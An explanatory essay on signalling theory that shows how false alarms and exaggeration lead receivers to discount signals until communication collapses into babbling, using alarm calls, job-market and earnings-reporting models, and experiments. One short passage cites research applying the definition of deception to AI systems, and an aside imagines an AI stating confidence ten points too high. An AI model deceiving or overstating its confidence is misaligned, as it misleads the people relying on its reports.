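# How deception erodes credibility: receiver discounting and the collapse of signals into babbling

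## What does it mean to discount a signal?

In signalling theory, a receiver discounts a signal when it responds to the signal less than it would if every sender were honest. The signal might be an alarm call, a courtship display, a job application or an advertisement. If some senders give a signal when it isn't true, and receivers can't tell them from honest senders, receivers have reason to trust every such signal a little less, including those from honest senders. Discounting may be slight, or receivers may ignore the signal altogether, in which case it is no use to anyone, including dishonest senders.

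### The signalling game

The usual model is the signalling game, which the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969. A sender observes the state of the world and can only respond by sending a signal. A receiver sees only the signal, then chooses an act. The act and the state together determine what each party gets. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, describe each party's behaviour as a rule. The sender's rule maps states to signals, the receiver's rule maps signals to acts, and either rule may involve chance. Lewis assumed rational players. Brian Skyrms later replaced rational choice with natural selection and simple learning, so that the same game covers people, birds and bacteria.

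Suppose some animals are feeding in the open, and one of them is positioned to see any predator that approaches. The state is either "predator" or "no predator". The sender is the animal with the view, and its signal is an alarm call or silence. The receivers are the animals with their heads down, who can flee or go on feeding. A receiver that flees may save its life if there is a predator, but misses a meal unnecessarily if there isn't.

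A predator is present with probability p = 0.1. Callers always call when there is one, and they call with probability d, the false-alarm rate, when there is none.

The same d can arise if every caller gives a false alarm now and then, or if a few do it constantly and most never do. The difference doesn't matter to receivers that cannot tell callers apart. Receivers judging a call also don't need to know whether false alarms come from cheats or from nervous animals that mistake a shadow for a hawk. The assumption that callers never miss a predator is a simplification. Under it, silence always means safety, so false alarms make calls less reliable but don't affect what silence means.

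### Belief and equilibrium

Before any call, a receiver's best estimate of the danger is p. This is its prior belief. After a call it has a posterior belief, and the link between the two is Bayes' rule, which Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Cheap Talk*, use in its standard form for games of this type:

P(state | signal) = P(signal | state) × P(state) / P(signal)

The bottom term is the total probability of the signal, added up over all the states in which senders give it. For the alarm this becomes

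P(predator | alarm) = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

The numerator counts the true alarms, and the denominator counts all alarms, true and false. If d is 0, the fraction equals 1, and a receiver who hears a call can be certain there is a predator. If d is 1, the fraction shrinks to p, and the receiver learns nothing from the call. Because safe moments are far more common than dangerous ones here, even a modest d makes false alarms a large share of the total.

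A meerkat can discount a signal without doing this division. Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, point out that a receiver may arrive at its best response through evolution or learning, without understanding the sender's strategy. The formula gives the condition that a well-adapted response would have to meet.

An equilibrium is a pair of rules, one for the sender and one for the receiver, such that neither party could do better by changing only its own rule. In a strict equilibrium, either party would do worse by making such a change. Economists mostly work with perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which also covers beliefs. Wolitzky (2024), in the MIT course notes *Lecture 4*, gives it three conditions: senders use only messages that serve them best given how the receiver responds, receivers choose the best act given their beliefs, and those beliefs follow from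 Bayes' rule for every message that senders actually use.

Biologists also apply a stricter test than equilibrium. An evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) is a strategy that, once common, no rare alternative can displace by natural selection. Equilibrium allows alternatives that do exactly as well as the common behaviour, and these can spread in a population by chance.

### Deception without intent

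Philosophers have traditionally defined deception as intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief. That definition is awkward for animals, many of which have no intentions about anyone's beliefs, so most researchers on animal signals have replaced intent with benefit. On this functional definition, a signal is deceptive when a sender gives it in the wrong state and benefits from misleading the receiver.

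*Altruistic Deception* (Birch, 2019) begins with the fork-tailed drongo, an African bird that gives alarm calls when no predator is about. Meerkats run from the prey they have caught, and the drongo swoops in and takes it. The drongo need not want the meerkats to believe anything, because selection maintains the false calls if they benefit the caller. Benefit thus replaces the older definition's criterion of intent in separating a deceptive signal from an accident. In the alarm example, a caller that scares the others away and eats the food they leave is deceiving them, but a nervous animal startled by a shadow is not, although d includes both.

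Definitions of deception differ on whether the receiver has to be harmed. Shea and colleagues require harm, as does Skyrms in his main definition. Birch does not, and gives the example of the pied babbler. Adult babblers make a purring call when they bring food to their fledglings, but they also purr without food just after an alarm, which draws the fledglings towards them and away from the predator. Birch counts this as deception that benefits the deceived. Such cases seem to be rare, and the deception that erodes credibility is mostly the kind that harms the receiver, like the drongo's.

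There is more agreement that an attempt to deceive must succeed to count as deception. Shea and colleagues treat a false call that no receiver acts on as only attempted deception. So when receivers stop responding to a signal, deception ends along with communication.

Researchers disagree about whether a receiver who discounts correctly is deceived at all. Fallis and Lewis hold that a male firefly is no longer misled by the female's flash once his expectations allow for predators that copy it. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, holds that a receiver with accurate beliefs can still be deceived.

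Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, apply the functional definition of deception from animal signals to AI systems. However, as Shkolnikov (2026) argues in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, a misleading output does not by itself show that a mechanism selected it because it would mislead.

### Information, response and value

Credibility is how far a sender's message moves the receiver's belief. For the alarm, it is the difference between the prior p and the posterior after a call. If receivers cannot tell callers apart, all callers have the same credibility, which depends on the group's average honesty, so even the most honest animal is believed no more than the others.

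A receiver's belief in a signal (credibility) and response to it (discounting) need not change together, so it is useful to keep three quantities separate.

Three quantities are relevant to discounting a signal. The first is the information in the signal, which depends only on how common the states are and on the sender's rule, not on what receivers do. The second is the receiver's response, meaning how often or how strongly it acts on the signal. The third is the signal's value to the receiver, meaning how much better the receiver does than it would by always choosing the single best act regardless of signals. Shea and colleagues use that no-signal payoff as their baseline, and they show how much information and value can differ. If a receiver reads every signal perfectly but always picks the worst possible act, the signals remain just as informative, but the receiver would do better without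 them.

Their less contrived example is courtship. Males are of high or low quality and can make a display that reduces their own payoff, though by less for high-quality males. A female gets a payoff of 2 from mating with a high-quality male, 0 from mating with a low-quality one, and 1 from declining. At one equilibrium, every high-quality male and a third of low-quality males display, and females accept half of the males that display. If displays were always honest, females would accept all of them. These figures imply that one male in four is of high quality, compared with one in two among those that display, so a display doubles the probability that a male is of high quality. But mating with a displaying male brings an average payoff of 1, the same as declining. Deception has removed the signal's whole benefit to females while leaving much of its information.

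In the alarm example, the order of events can be different. The information in the call, measured in bits, starts to fall as soon as d rises above zero, but the response need not change at first. Because ignoring a real alarm can be fatal, an animal may keep fleeing from every call until d passes a response threshold, d*, above which it does better to ignore the call. The value of the call falls throughout, since the animal loses a meal with each false alarm. So a field biologist who sees animals still fleeing from every call cannot conclude that the call is as informative as before.

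### Cheap talk and babbling

Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it has no direct effect on anyone's payoff and nobody can check it on receipt. Such a message matters only through what the receiver does in response, but Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argue that this effect can be large. In their example, a firm called Rayco wants to put a new employee, Sally, in a demanding job if her ability is high and an undemanding one if it is low. Sally knows her ability and would be unhappy in the wrong job, so she tells Rayco the truth, and Rayco believes her without certificates or costly proof.

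An alarm call comes close to cheap talk. Birch notes that an audible call may draw a predator's attention to the caller, but a false alarm doesn't carry even that risk, since no predator is there to hear it.

Every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, in which signals carry no information and receivers ignore them.

Suppose first that the receiver does the same thing whatever it hears. Then every message brings the sender the same result, and since messages cost nothing, the sender has no reason to prefer one to another. It may as well choose at random. (If messages were costly, an ignored sender would save its breath, which is why the argument belongs to cheap talk.)

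Suppose the sender chooses its message at random, with the same probabilities in every state. P(signal | state) is then the same for all states, so it cancels from the numerator and denominator of Bayes' rule, and the posterior equals the prior. The receiver learns nothing from any message, so its best response is to ignore the sender and act as it would have with no message. A sender who is ignored gains nothing by changing its messages, so the two strategies form an equilibrium. It might be tempted to try a message that nobody normally sends, but the equilibrium holds if the receiver treats that message like any other.

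Babbling can be an equilibrium even when the two parties want the same thing, as Sally and Rayco do. Rayco initially thinks Sally is equally likely to have high or low ability. It earns 1 for correctly placing her in the demanding job, 3 for correctly placing her in the undemanding one and nothing for a mistake. If it ignores her, it always gives her the undemanding job and earns 1.5 on average. If she tells the truth and it listens, it earns 2 on average. In the alarm example, where callers never miss a predator, babbling occurs at d = 1. Callers then call all the time, and receivers do whatever is best given a constant one-in-ten risk.

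Babbling is always possible but not necessarily likely. Farrell and Rabin call it absurd in a case like Sally's, where she and her listener share a language and she has no motive to lie. They say people start with the usual meaning of the words, then assess credibility by asking questions like "Why would she want me to think that?"

Evolutionary results are more mixed. Martínez reports in *Deception as Cooperation* that in the simplest games of common interest, with as many signals as states and acts, only perfect signalling is evolutionarily stable, so babbling is an equilibrium there but is not evolutionarily stable. When there are spare messages, even informative talk may be only neutrally stable, meaning that rare alternatives may do equally well but never better, because a mutant that reacts differently to a message nobody sends loses nothing by doing so. *Communication, Renegotiation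 and Coordination with Private Values* (2020) describes neutral stability as typically the most one can expect of cheap talk.

However, simulated populations often end up babbling when one state is much more common than the other. Shea and colleagues explain that an animal that always does what suits the common state already does well, while one that heeds signals loses out whenever it meets a sender whose signals mean nothing. This makes it hard for signalling to get started. The odds are similarly uneven in the alarm example, where a predator is present one time in ten.

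## How much information do false signals take from honest senders?

In the alarm example, a predator is present in 100 of every 1,000 moments (p = 0.1) and absent in the other 900. If callers give a false alarm in one safe moment out of ten (d = 0.1), receivers hear 100 true alarms and 90 false ones. The probability that a call means a predator is then p / (p + (1 − p)d) = 100/190, or about 0.53. Nearly half of all calls are false, even though callers stay silent in nine safe moments out of ten. At d = 0.3 there are 270 false alarms to the same 100 true ones, and the probability falls to 0.27. At d = 1 it is 0.1, the same as the prior.

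When receivers can't tell callers apart, honest callers lose as much credibility as the cheat does. Suppose ten animals take equal turns on watch. Nine never give a false alarm, and the tenth calls in every safe moment, so the group's false-alarm rate is 0.1. If receivers put the probability of a predator at 0.1 before a call, a call raises it only to 0.53, even when the caller is one of the nine and there is always a predator. Without the cheat, a call would raise it to 1, so one cheat removes more than half of the increase in belief that an honest call would produce.

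Wild groups live with false alarms. *Comprehension of own and other species' alarm calls in sooty mangabey vocal development* draws on 310 hours of observing individual sooty mangabeys, a West African monkey. The observed animals were the first to raise the alarm in 86 encounters, and in 23 of these, just over a quarter, the caller had probably seen nothing dangerous. If predators were as common as in the alarm example, d would be only about 0.04. These false alarms look like mistakes, since young juveniles gave more than half of their alarms to harmless animals and objects, while adults mostly called at real threats.

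### The loss in bits

Mutual information is how much, in bits, knowing the signal reduces uncertainty about the state on average. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For an event with probability q, the uncertainty is

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

Before any call, a receiver's uncertainty is H(0.1) = 0.47 bits, about half that of a coin toss, because safety is already a good bet. Silence removes all of it, since callers never miss a predator. An alarm leaves whatever uncertainty remains in the posterior. The information in the signal is therefore

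I = H(p) − P(alarm) × H(P(predator | alarm))

At d = 0 the posterior is 1, so no uncertainty remains and I is the full 0.47 bits. At d = 0.1 receivers hear an alarm in 19% of moments, and each alarm leaves them with H(0.53) ≈ 1 bit of uncertainty, so I ≈ 0.47 − 0.19 × 1 = 0.28 bits. The same steps give the other rows.

| False-alarm rate d | Probability of an alarm | Posterior after an alarm | Information (bits) |
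|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 |

The first false alarms remove the most information. Raising d from 0 to 0.1 removes 0.19 bits, two fifths of the information the call carries at d = 0, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 removes only 0.01. This difference comes from the slope of the formula for I. Over a long run, each extra false alarm removes log₂(1/f) bits, where f is the share of alarms that are already false. That is 3.6 bits at d = 0.01, where about 8% of alarms are false, 1.1 bits at d = 0.1, and 0.15 bits near d = 1, where nine alarms in ten are false.

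In an honest group, a receiver that hears a call is sure there is a predator, and a few false alarms remove that certainty from every true call. In a group where false alarms are already common, receivers have no such certainty to lose. These differences may not show in the animals' behaviour while d is below the response threshold.

### Exaggeration on a scale

An alarm is all or nothing, but many signals come in degrees, such as a company's reported profit or an applicant's account of their own skill. Let θ be the true value, varying across senders with mean 0 and variance 1. Each sender gives the message m = θ + b, where b is that sender's exaggeration. Suppose that b is independent of θ and that both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The receiver sees only m, and its best estimate of θ is

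estimate = β(m − mean of b), where β = var(θ) / (var(θ) + var(b))

The response coefficient β is the amount by which the estimate rises when the message rises by 1.

The receiver subtracts the average exaggeration, then shrinks the remainder towards the average sender's value, because a high message may come from a high θ or from an unusually large b. If b has mean 1 and variance 1, then β = 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. When a truthful sender whose value is 2 reports 2, the receiver subtracts 1, halves the remainder, and estimates the value at 0.5.

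Other senders with the same true value do better. One who exaggerates by the average amount reports 3, and the receiver puts them at 1. One who exaggerates by 2 reports 4 and gets 1.5. Over the whole population the receiver's errors average out to zero, but a truthful sender gets an estimate 0.5 lower, on average, than an average exaggerator with the same true value. Truthful senders with high values lose most, because shrinking pulls them down furthest. (Truthful senders below −1 come out ahead, since shrinking pulls them up.)

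Now suppose every sender exaggerates by exactly 1. The variance of b is 0, so β is 1, and the receiver subtracts 1 from each message and recovers θ exactly. The average exaggeration is the same as before, but no information is lost. With a variance of 1, the message leaves half of the original variance in θ unexplained, and the receiver cannot recover it. Exaggeration therefore destroys information when it is unpredictable, because receivers can subtract a predictable exaggeration without loss. They could do the same with an AI system whose stated confidence was always ten points too high.

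Accountants know this result from a model that Fischer and Verrecchia published in 2000. Nguyen's lecture slides, *Reporting Bias* (2015), derive it step by step. A manager sees the firm's earnings and adds a bias, b, before reporting them, and investors set the share price from the report. The manager's stake in the price, x, may be positive or negative. For example, a manager about to receive stock options may want a low price. Investors know how x varies across managers but not its value for this one. The bias reduces the manager's payoff by cb²/2, where c measures how hard it is to distort the accounts. The manager's best choice is b = βx/c, where β is how much the share price rises for each unit of reported earnings.

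Discounting also reduces exaggeration, because the manager's choice of bias depends on β. Suppose that the firm's value and x both have variance 1, that earnings measure the value exactly, and that c = 1. If investors took reports at face value, managers would set b = x, the bias would have variance 1, and investors' best response would be β = 0.5. But at β = 0.5 managers would distort less, so the equilibrium is β = 0.68. Lowering c makes distortion easier, and β falls to 0.5 at c = 0.5 and 0.2 at c = 0.1.

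The option to distort can also hurt managers. Nguyen derives that managers as a group gain from it only if the variance of x exceeds the square of its mean, that is, if investors are unsure enough about which way a manager wants to move the price. When everyone knows that managers want a higher price, investors subtract the expected bias from the report, so distorting it hurts managers without persuading investors.

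Ferri, Zheng and Zou (2017), in *Uncertainty in Managers' Reporting Objectives and Investors' Response to Earnings Reports*, tested the central prediction using a change in American law. In 2006 the Securities and Exchange Commission made companies disclose much more about executive pay, including the performance targets behind bonuses, so investors knew more about what each manager stood to gain. The rules applied to fiscal years ending on or after 15 December 2006, so firms with a December year-end had to comply almost a year before firms whose year ended in September, October or November. The researchers compared how strongly share prices in the two groups reacted to earnings surprises. The reaction coefficient rose by 0.925 more in the December firms than in the other group, a difference equal to about 20% of its earlier level of 4.571.

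The gain came almost entirely from profitable firms, and it was larger where pay disclosure had improved most. A placebo comparison one year earlier found no difference between the groups. The result depends on the new rules not having raised the coefficient in some other way, such as by making accounts harder to distort. Ferri and colleagues looked at the alternatives and concluded that any such side effects would have lowered it.

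### When exaggeration goes with the truth

The formula for β assumes that b is independent of θ, but this is often false. If both have variance 1 and their correlation is r, a receiver can recover a share (1 + r)/2 of the variation in θ from the message. This share is half when r is 0 and three quarters when r is 0.5. Exaggeration therefore removes less information when senders with higher θ tend to exaggerate more.

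Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, model a case in which gaming makes a signal less informative. Senders differ in what they would do if nobody were judging them and in how easily they can game the signal. As the stakes rise, the signal carries more information about gaming ability and less about the trait that receivers care about. Showing the signal to new observers can therefore make it less informative for existing ones, because the larger audience raises the stakes.

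*Stakes and Signals*, an economics working paper, reports contrary evidence from Brazil. It compares similar students who took the same standardized test, some as a low-stakes check on their schools and some as the entrance exam for the country's top universities. The gap between rich and poor students was wider on the high-stakes exam, as expected if wealthy students paid for coaching. Yet the high-stakes scores predicted college performance better. Presumably whatever got students coached also helped them later, which means a positive r in the formula above. The test was thus less fair but more accurate when the stakes were high.

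### When everyone inflates

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) works out how much senders exaggerate when they all want a higher estimate and lying is costly. Each sender's true value lies between 0 and 1, and the sender can claim any value in that range. The cost may be effort, the risk of a penalty or a dislike of lying. In Kartik's worked example, it is k times the square of the exaggeration.

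Senders can't all stay honest in this model. If everyone told the truth, receivers would take claims at face value, and a tiny exaggeration would raise the receiver's estimate by its full amount with almost no penalty to the sender. So senders exaggerate, and receivers come to expect it. The exaggeration stops growing when the added penalty for a slightly bigger lie equals the added gain.

Suppose all true values are equally common, k is 1, and each sender wants the receiver's estimate to be 0.25 too high. In the solution to Kartik's equations for this case, a sender whose true value is 0.5 claims 0.74, and a receiver who hears 0.74 correctly concludes 0.5. Senders who claim 0.5 normally have a true value of 0.28, so a receiver who hears 0.5 concludes 0.28. An honest sender whose true value is 0.5 therefore gets an estimate of 0.28, because the receiver can't tell an honest 0.5 from an inflated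 one. Inflation deceives nobody over this range, which fits Sobel's point that lies need not be deceptive, but senders still incur the lying cost.

Information does disappear at the top of the scale. In this example, every sender above 0.66 claims exactly 1, the highest possible value. The receiver can only place them all at 0.83, the middle of their range, which underrates the best senders most. Kartik proves that some of this crowding at the top occurs however large k is, though a high k keeps it small and brings the other claims close to the truth. With a low k, claims become extremely inflated and most senders crowd together. The problem is worse for alarm calls because there are only two messages, so a caller who wants to overstate the danger has to use the same call that means a real predator.

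Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, remove the upper limit on claims. In their example, lying carries no penalty, but some receivers believe every claim. If a quarter of the audience is that naive, and the sender wants the average estimate to be 0.25 too high, the sender adds 1 to every claim. Sophisticated receivers subtract 1 and recover the truth. Naive receivers overestimate by 1, which raises the average by the 0.25 the sender wanted. The fewer naive receivers there are, the more the sender has to exaggerate to get the same average.

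An experiment with real money found this kind of inflation, but not the full predicted penalty for modest claims. In *Communication in context*, Casella, Kartik and colleagues (2018) gave a sender $10 to split with a receiver if the receiver agreed to play; otherwise each got $2. Beforehand, the sender could make a non-binding promise of any whole number of dollars. In a second version, two senders competed for one receiver.

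In the laboratory, competition between senders raised the average promise from 4.9 to 5.9 dollars but did not significantly change how much senders gave or how much receivers expected. With a single sender, promises of 6 dollars were rare, and the sender gave nothing after more than half of them. Under competition, the sender gave nothing after fewer than one in five, and people treated a promise of 6 much as they had treated a promise of 5 from a single sender. Receivers still believed a promise of 5 under competition, at least over the few rounds of a laboratory session, and on average it led to about the same payment as a promise of 6.

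de Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011) ran a different experiment, in which senders could back up their messages by throwing money away. Of the models they compared, Kartik's lying-cost model fitted the behaviour best. Senders mostly relied on words, and those with high values began burning money to be believed only as the interests of the two sides moved further apart.

### Do listeners correct for exaggerated voices?

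People can sound bigger by lengthening the vocal tract, the passage between the vocal folds and the lips, because a longer tract lowers the resonances of the voice. Taller people tend to have longer tracts, so the cue is partly honest. In *Efficacy in deceptive vocal exaggeration of human body size*, Pisanski and Reby (2021) tested whether listeners allow for exaggeration. They made 120 recordings of 20 men and 20 women, who each spoke five vowels naturally, then trying to sound large, then trying to sound small.

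In the first experiment, 97 listeners estimated each speaker's height on a sliding scale, then, in a separate block, judged whether each voice was natural, exaggerated or made to sound small. On average, they overestimated the height of men trying to sound large by 3.4 cm and of women by 1.9 cm, and they underestimated speakers trying to sound small by about 4 cm. They classified 51% of the voices correctly, against 33% for guessing. Oddly, the fakes that misled them most about height were the ones they later spotted.

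Noticing a fake and allowing for it appear to be separate steps. In the second experiment, 98 new listeners judged whether each voice was faked just before they estimated the speaker's height. They were no better at detecting fakes, but their height errors were about half as large. When they caught a speaker exaggerating, they no longer greatly overestimated that speaker's height.

The results fit the distinction between predictable and unpredictable exaggeration fairly well. Listeners still got much of the information about who was taller than whom. The correlation between men's true and estimated heights was 0.48 when the men exaggerated and 0.44 when they spoke naturally. One reason is that taller men lowered their resonances more when exaggerating. Pisanski and Reby point out that if all men exaggerated, women choosing among them could still rank them, but a man comparing a rival with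 himself needs to know the rival's absolute height and could get it wrong.

The design could not show whether listeners would subtract an exaggeration common to everyone. Natural, enlarged and shrunken voices came in equal numbers and random order, so listeners had no constant bias to learn and could correct only by detecting each fake separately. There may be no constant bias in ordinary life either, because people differ in how well they can exaggerate. Belyk, Waters and colleagues (2022), in *Individual differences in vocal size exaggeration*, used magnetic resonance imaging to film people's vocal tracts while they imitated larger and smaller versions of their own voices. Some matched the target almost perfectly, while others could barely change their vocal tract. The poor imitators had little or no effect on how tall listeners thought they were. A listener who discounted every deep voice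 by the same amount would therefore underestimate the size of deep-voiced speakers who can't exaggerate.

Receivers are harder to deceive when they know the sender. In *Static and dynamic formant scaling conveys body size and aggression*, Anikin, Pisanski and Reby (2022) altered the resonances of recorded voices by computer. Listeners who already knew a speaker's natural voice were less often fooled about the speaker's size.

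## How often can senders deceive before receivers stop responding?

A receiver does well to respond to a signal for as long as responding pays more, on average, than ignoring it. How many false signals that allows depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. In the alarm example, suppose that fleeing from a real predator saves an animal L, after allowing for the meal it leaves, and that fleeing from nothing costs it c. In any moment a true alarm comes with probability p and a false one with probability (1 − p)d. Compared with an animal that ignores every call, one that flees from every call therefore gains

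pL − (1 − p)dc

This gain falls to zero at the response threshold:

d* = pL / ((1 − p)c)

With p = 0.1, L = 4 and c = 1, d* is 0.4/0.9, or 0.44.

At the threshold, four alarms in five are false. Missing a predator does four times as much harm as fleeing needlessly, so fleeing breaks even when false alarms outnumber true ones by four to one. The threshold is proportional to L, so it is 0.22 if L is 2 and 0.89 if L is 8. It also falls when predators are rarer, because there are fewer true alarms to make up for the false ones. If a predator is present in only one moment in twenty, d* is 0.21.

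The signal's value to the receiver falls linearly with d, from 0.4 per moment at d = 0 to zero at d*. At d = 0.1 the call has lost two fifths of its information but less than a quarter of its value. At d* it still carries 0.11 bits, but the receiver gains nothing by listening, because a call raises the probability of a predator only from 0.1 to 0.2, where fleeing and feeding are equally good. An animal with L = 8 would still gain 0.4 per moment by fleeing from the same calls.

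In *The Evolution of Animal Communication*, Searcy and Nowicki (2005) call a signal "honest on average" if receivers do better by assessing it than by ignoring it. They credit the idea to 1993 work by Rufus Johnstone and Alan Grafen. The phrase can mislead, since an alarm call at d = 0.4 meets this standard although 78% of the alarms are false. Searcy and Nowicki concede that the standard is hard to apply in practice. A biologist needs to know what receivers gain and lose by responding, as well as how many calls are true and false. Johnstone and Grafen were questioning the strict form of the handicap principle, which holds that signals stay honest because they are costly. They argued that costs cannot rule out dishonesty altogether if senders follow several different strategies at equilibrium.

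### When only silence is informative

The threshold rests on the assumption that an animal with no information would keep feeding, which is true only if L/c is below (1 − p)/p, or 9 here. If L is 12, an animal that always stays under cover does better by 0.3 per moment than one that always feeds, so without any calls it would hide all the time. The formula then gives d* = 1.33, and since d can't exceed 1, no rate of false alarms could make it worth feeding through a call.

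An alarm does not change what such an animal does, because it would have hidden anyway. It benefits from silence, which means that feeding is safe. The signal is worth (1 − p)(1 − d)c per moment, which is 0.9 when callers are honest and reaches zero only at d = 1. At d = 0.95 the signal is worth 0.045, but the animals still hide at every call, as they would in an honest group.

This result depends on callers never missing a predator. If they miss one in ten, an animal that hears no call is still at some risk, and with L = 12 it does better to feed than to hide only while d is below 0.87. Above that rate, animals do best to stay hidden whether or not they hear a call. The rest of the section returns to L = 4, where an animal that hears nothing useful keeps feeding.

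### How senders react

So far d has been fixed, but callers also adjust to what receivers do. Suppose a caller gains G = 1 from a false call if receivers respond, because they leave food behind, and loses k = 0.3 in effort and feeding time on every call, true or false. Let r be the probability that receivers respond to a call. The caller's average gain from a false call is rG − k, which is positive only if r is above k/G, or 0.3.

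If receivers fled from every call, each false call would gain the caller 0.7, and callers would give more of them until d passed 0.44. Receivers would then do better to ignore calls. But if they ignored every call, each false one would lose the caller 0.3, so callers would stop giving them, and receivers would do better to flee again. The two sides balance only at d = 0.44 and r = 0.3. At this balance, the receivers' payoffs determine how often callers lie, and the callers' payoffs determine how often receivers respond.

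At the balance point, receivers act on only 30% of alarms, true or false. Suppose that a true alarm earns the caller B = 2 when receivers act on it, perhaps because its offspring escape. The caller's payoff from a true alarm is 2 − 0.3 = 1.7 in an honest group, but 0.3 × 2 − 0.3 = 0.3 at the balance point. The receivers' gain from having the signal falls from 0.4 per moment to 0. A false call also earns the liar 0.3 × 1 − 0.3 = 0. Every animal would do better in an honest group, but none can improve its own payoff by changing alone.

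Making calls more expensive doesn't reduce lying until the cost exceeds what a lie can earn:

| Cost of a call (k) | False-alarm rate (d) | Share of alarms that receivers act on | Honest caller's payoff per true alarm | Receivers' gain per moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.44 | 3% | 0.03 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 30% | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.44 | 60% | 0.6 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 100% | 0.9 | 0.4 |

While the cost k is below G, raising it makes receivers respond more often but doesn't change the false-alarm rate. Honest callers benefit even though they also bear the higher cost, because receivers believe them more often. Receivers don't benefit until k passes G, when they get the full gain at once.

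The response rate r = k/G depends only on a false caller's cost, k, and gain, G. If the 0.3 were a punishment for false callers alone, receivers would still respond to 30% of calls, but an honest caller would get 0.6 per true alarm instead of 0.3. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* reaches a similar conclusion for fully honest signalling, where the cost to honest senders at equilibrium does not affect the equilibrium's stability and can even be negative.

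Wagner's *The Dynamics of Costly Signaling* describes the same balance in Michael Spence's job market model, in which schooling doesn't make workers more productive but costs able workers less than others. Employers pay an able worker 2 and a less able one 1, so a less able worker gains 1 by passing as able. If schooling costs less able workers only 0.3, that is too little to deter them. In one equilibrium, employers treat the credential as genuine with probability 0.3 and otherwise pay everyone the average wage. All the able workers and some of the less able ones get the schooling.

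### When deception stays rare

The balance at 0.44 assumes that a caller can profit from a lie in any safe moment, which is often untrue. If a false call benefits the caller only when another animal has just found something worth taking, and that happens in 20% of safe moments, then d is 0.2 even when callers lie at every chance. That is below d*, so receivers should still flee from every call, and deception persists because it is too rare to be worth resisting. Honest callers still get 1.7, false callers get 0.7 each time, and the signal is still worth 0.22 per moment to receivers.

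This is probably the best reading of the drongo, whose false alarms make up only part of its calls. Scott, Kiers and West (2025), in *The evolution of signaling and monitoring in plant–fungal networks*, cite it as a case where dishonest signals can be stable in principle, since they are infrequent enough to leave some benefit in responding. (Whether animals respond less as false alarms become more common is a separate, empirical question.)

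If the share of safe moments in which a lie pays rose from 20% to 40%, receivers would still flee from every call, but their gain would shrink from 0.22 to 0.04. Past 44%, the only remaining equilibrium is the one with r = 0.3, and an honest caller's payoff drops from 1.7 to 0.3.

### How communication collapses

Even the balance at r = 0.3 can fail, for example when senders lose almost nothing by calling. As k approaches zero, so does k/G, and receivers respond to fewer and fewer calls. At k = 0.03 they act on three true alarms in a hundred, although a call is as informative as it was at k = 0.3, since d is still 0.44. At k = 0, when senders can lie in any safe moment, receivers stop responding.

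*An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* (Kane and Zollman, 2015) uses the Sir Philip Sidney game to find how likely a population is to reach a partly honest state. In this game, a child is either needy or healthy and can send a costly signal to a parent, who decides whether to give it a resource. When the signal's cost is too low to keep healthy children honest, the game has an equilibrium in which some of them signal and parents respond only some of the time. As in the alarm example, the parent's probability of responding is the cost of the signal divided by a healthy child's gain from the resource. This equilibrium exists only if a parent who didn't know the child's state would keep the resource, which corresponds to L/c below 9.

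Kane and Zollman generated 1,000 random versions of the game and started each from 1,000 random populations. In games that offered both a low-cost and a high-cost signal, most versions led to partial honesty more often than to full honesty. But when the signal's cost was close to zero, populations seldom reached the partly honest state, which at that cost was almost the same as one where parents never respond.

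Communication also collapses if honest callers give up before liars do. A true call is worth making only if rB is more than k. If B is 0.5, with G still 1 and k still 0.3, honest callers need receivers to respond to more than 60% of calls, while liars need only 30%. Because liars can call in any safe moment, false alarms lower the response rate, and once it drops below 60%, honest callers stop calling. The remaining calls are all false, so receivers ignore them, and soon nobody calls. When true and false calls cost the same, the balance at r = 0.3 holds only if B exceeds G.

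A true alarm may well cost more than a false one, since a real predator might hear it. Whether a caller keeps calling then depends on the benefit of a call relative to its cost. If a true call costs 0.9 and earns 2 when receivers respond, honest callers need a response rate above 45%, so they give up before the liars, even though B is twice G. If calling carries a penalty only for liars, the liars give up first, because honest callers can keep calling at any response rate above zero.

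Scott and colleagues describe an extreme case. When an insect attacks one plant, other plants connected to it by a network of root fungi increase their defences, and some biologists think the first plant is warning them. Their model has plants on small patches whose offspring compete for the same places. A warning helps competitors defend themselves, so B is in effect negative, and natural selection removed honest warnings at every setting of the model. This changes little even if the neighbours are relatives, because helping one relative harms others nearby.

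In the model, a plant gains by sending a false warning because competing neighbours waste resources on defence. False warnings therefore spread at first, but no honest warnings make the signal worth responding to, so receivers evolve to ignore it and the deception ends. Honest warnings could evolve if plants could direct them to relatives, or if the relatives they helped were not also their competitors. Fungi trade nutrients for the plants' carbon and do better when the plants are healthy, so in the model a fungus can evolve to warn plants honestly and never gains by deceiving them.

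### Does the balance last?

The balance at d = 0.44 and r = 0.3 is an equilibrium but not an ESS. If a few receivers begin to ignore every call, they do exactly as well as the others at d = 0.44, so selection doesn't remove them. In a contest between animals of the same kind, such as rivals who may fight or back down, a rare strategy that spreads begins to meet copies of itself, which can lower its payoff and make it rare again. Receivers in the alarm game meet only callers, so a strategy that spreads among them doesn't lower its own payoff in this way.

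In any game where the two parties have distinct roles, an ESS must be a strict equilibrium, a result that goes back to Selten's *A note on evolutionarily stable strategies in asymmetric animal conflicts* (1978). Geritz (2011) gives a short proof in lecture notes. Every behaviour in a mixture earns the same payoff, so a mixture isn't strict and can't be an ESS. The case where lies are possible in only 20% of safe moments is an ESS, because each side would lose by changing its behaviour.

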